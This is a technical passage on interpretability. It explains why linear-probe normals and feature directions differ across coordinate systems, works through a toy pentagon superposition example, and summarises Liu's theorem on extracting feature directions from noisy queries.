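Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that interpretability researchers often treat normals and feature directions as interchangeable. Training a linear probe to detect a property from activations gives a normal. The difference between the average activations with and without the property gives the kind of direction that a feature adds to the activations. Both are lists of d numbers, and researchers compare them by angle or use probe weights to steer the model.

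Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting normals into directions can work in every coordinate system. In the plane, suppose a rule converts the normal (1, 0) into a direction m. A change of coordinates that keeps h_1 and replaces h_2 with sh_1 + th_2, where t is not zero, leaves this normal unchanged, so it must leave m unchanged too. Only the zero vector is unchanged for every s and t, and it is not a direction. Converting normals into directions therefore requires a reason to prefer one set of lengths and angles over the others.

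The pentagon has the same problem. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the first coordinate of every normal, the network's outputs don't change.

| Feature | Angle of its direction | Angle of its normal | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 57.0° | 80.8° | 23.8° |
| 3 | 160.0° | 124.5° | 35.5° |

(Features 4 and 5 mirror features 3 and 2.) The training loss is the same for this pentagon and the regular one, because it depends only on the inner products r_i·w_j and the biases. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe earlier work on a toy model with separate writing and reading weights, and its findings also concern these inner products. But a penalty on large weights would favour the regular pentagon, because the squared entries of its writing and reading weights sum to 10, compared with 15.6 for the stretched version.

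Language models have similar freedom. They compute the probability of each possible next word from the inner product between the final activation and a vector for that word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying the word vectors by A and the final activations by A⁻ᵀ changes no probability. Yao and colleagues give another example from attention heads, which compare "query" and "key" vectors by their inner products. In the basic design, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose preserves these inner products, so the angle between two keys can change while the network computes the same function.

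Queries also miss any feature that the outputs don't use. If a sixth feature wrote to a third coordinate that no output used, activation data could reveal its direction but queries to the readout could not. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes the opposite error, arguing that methods that use only activations are likely to find patterns in the activations rather than the features that the model's computation uses. A researcher who has both the directions and the normals can check for this error by calculating r_i·w_j, which measures how strongly feature j drives output i.

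### Liu's theorem on noisy queries

Methods that look for bends need a function like ReLU, whereas many language models use smooth ones. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves that queries can work without bends. The unknown function has the form

f(h) = σ_1(v_1·h) + … + σ_n(v_n·h),

where each v_i is a unit vector and each response σ_i is an unknown function of one number. There can be more directions than dimensions. The researcher chooses h and receives a value that differs from f(h) by at most ε. Liu assumes that:

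- σ_i(0) = 0 for every i, which only fixes a constant;
- no response changes by more than L times the change in its input;
- the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least γ.

The researcher chooses a target accuracy ε′, a radius R and a failure probability δ. If ε is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm finds a function of the same form that is within ε′ of f for every h of length up to R. It can also return a list of directions, each within ε′ of some v_i or −v_i. The list covers every v_i whose response differs from every straight-line function by at least ε′ somewhere between −R and R.

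The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in n, d, L, R, 1/γ, 1/ε′ and log(1/δ). The permitted noise ε is one divided by a polynomial in the same quantities. Liu does not specify the exponents, so the theorem does not determine how many queries a particular network would need.

The pentagon shows why straight-line responses have to be excluded. If every response were σ_i(z) = z, f would be the sum of the w_i·h, which is zero for every h, so querying f would reveal nothing about the directions. The sign of each v_i is undetermined because σ_i(v_i·h) can also be written as a different response to −v_i·h.

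The proof uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves. A function that varies only along v_i consists only of waves along v_i, so the transform of f is concentrated on n lines through the origin. Liu multiplies f by a wide Gaussian to keep the integrals finite, which thickens each line into a narrow tube. The algorithm averages products of f at pairs of random points to estimate how much of the transform lies near a chosen slice of the space. It tries a grid of values for the first two coordinates in a random basis. Once it has fixed these away from the origin, at most one tube is nearby, so it can find the remaining coordinates one at a time without the number of candidates growing.

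The pentagon's summed readout satisfies the assumptions with L = 1 and γ = 0.588, the sine of 144°. Up to radius 1.618, each response differs from the nearest straight line by 0.39 at its worst point, so the theorem covers all five directions for any ε′ below that. (The proof requires at least three dimensions, so we have to add a third coordinate that f ignores.)

Opposite features do not count as separate directions, because the angle between them is 180°, whose sine is zero. Their responses combine into a single function of position along the line they share. If both biases are zero and the network subtracts one output from the other, this function is ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Because it is linear, the algorithm may not find even the shared line.

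### Passive samples and language models

Liu's algorithm has to choose its own activations, including ones far from any that the network normally produces. A researcher who is given random activations and their values of f has a much harder problem. Liu cites lower bounds showing that, for algorithms that use the data only through averages, the effort can grow exponentially with the smaller of n and d. Someone with only the activations has even less information. But these lower bounds concern the hardest cases, and sparse activations from the pentagon are easy to cluster by angle.

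Liu sees the theorem as a reason for optimism about superposition, because individual features are identifiable whenever their responses are nonlinear. But the directions v_i are readout normals, so on the stretched pentagon the algorithm would return normals at angles such as 80.8° and 124.5°, and the researcher would still have to find out what each feature writes.

The theorem also requires the function to be close to a sum of one-directional responses in a known space. The layers of a language model that follow a given activation can combine features in other ways, and any departure from such a sum counts as noise, of which the theorem tolerates very little. Suppose a later layer multiplies the strengths of two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). For any nonzero number c,

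h_1h_2 = ¼(ch_1 + h_2/c)² − ¼(ch_1 − h_2/c)².

The product can therefore be written as a sum of two one-directional responses in infinitely many ways, none of which uses the directions of the two features. Liu's limit on how fast a response can change excludes these squares. But a researcher who fitted such a sum to a limited region of activations could still reproduce the product exactly and report two directions that belong to neither feature.
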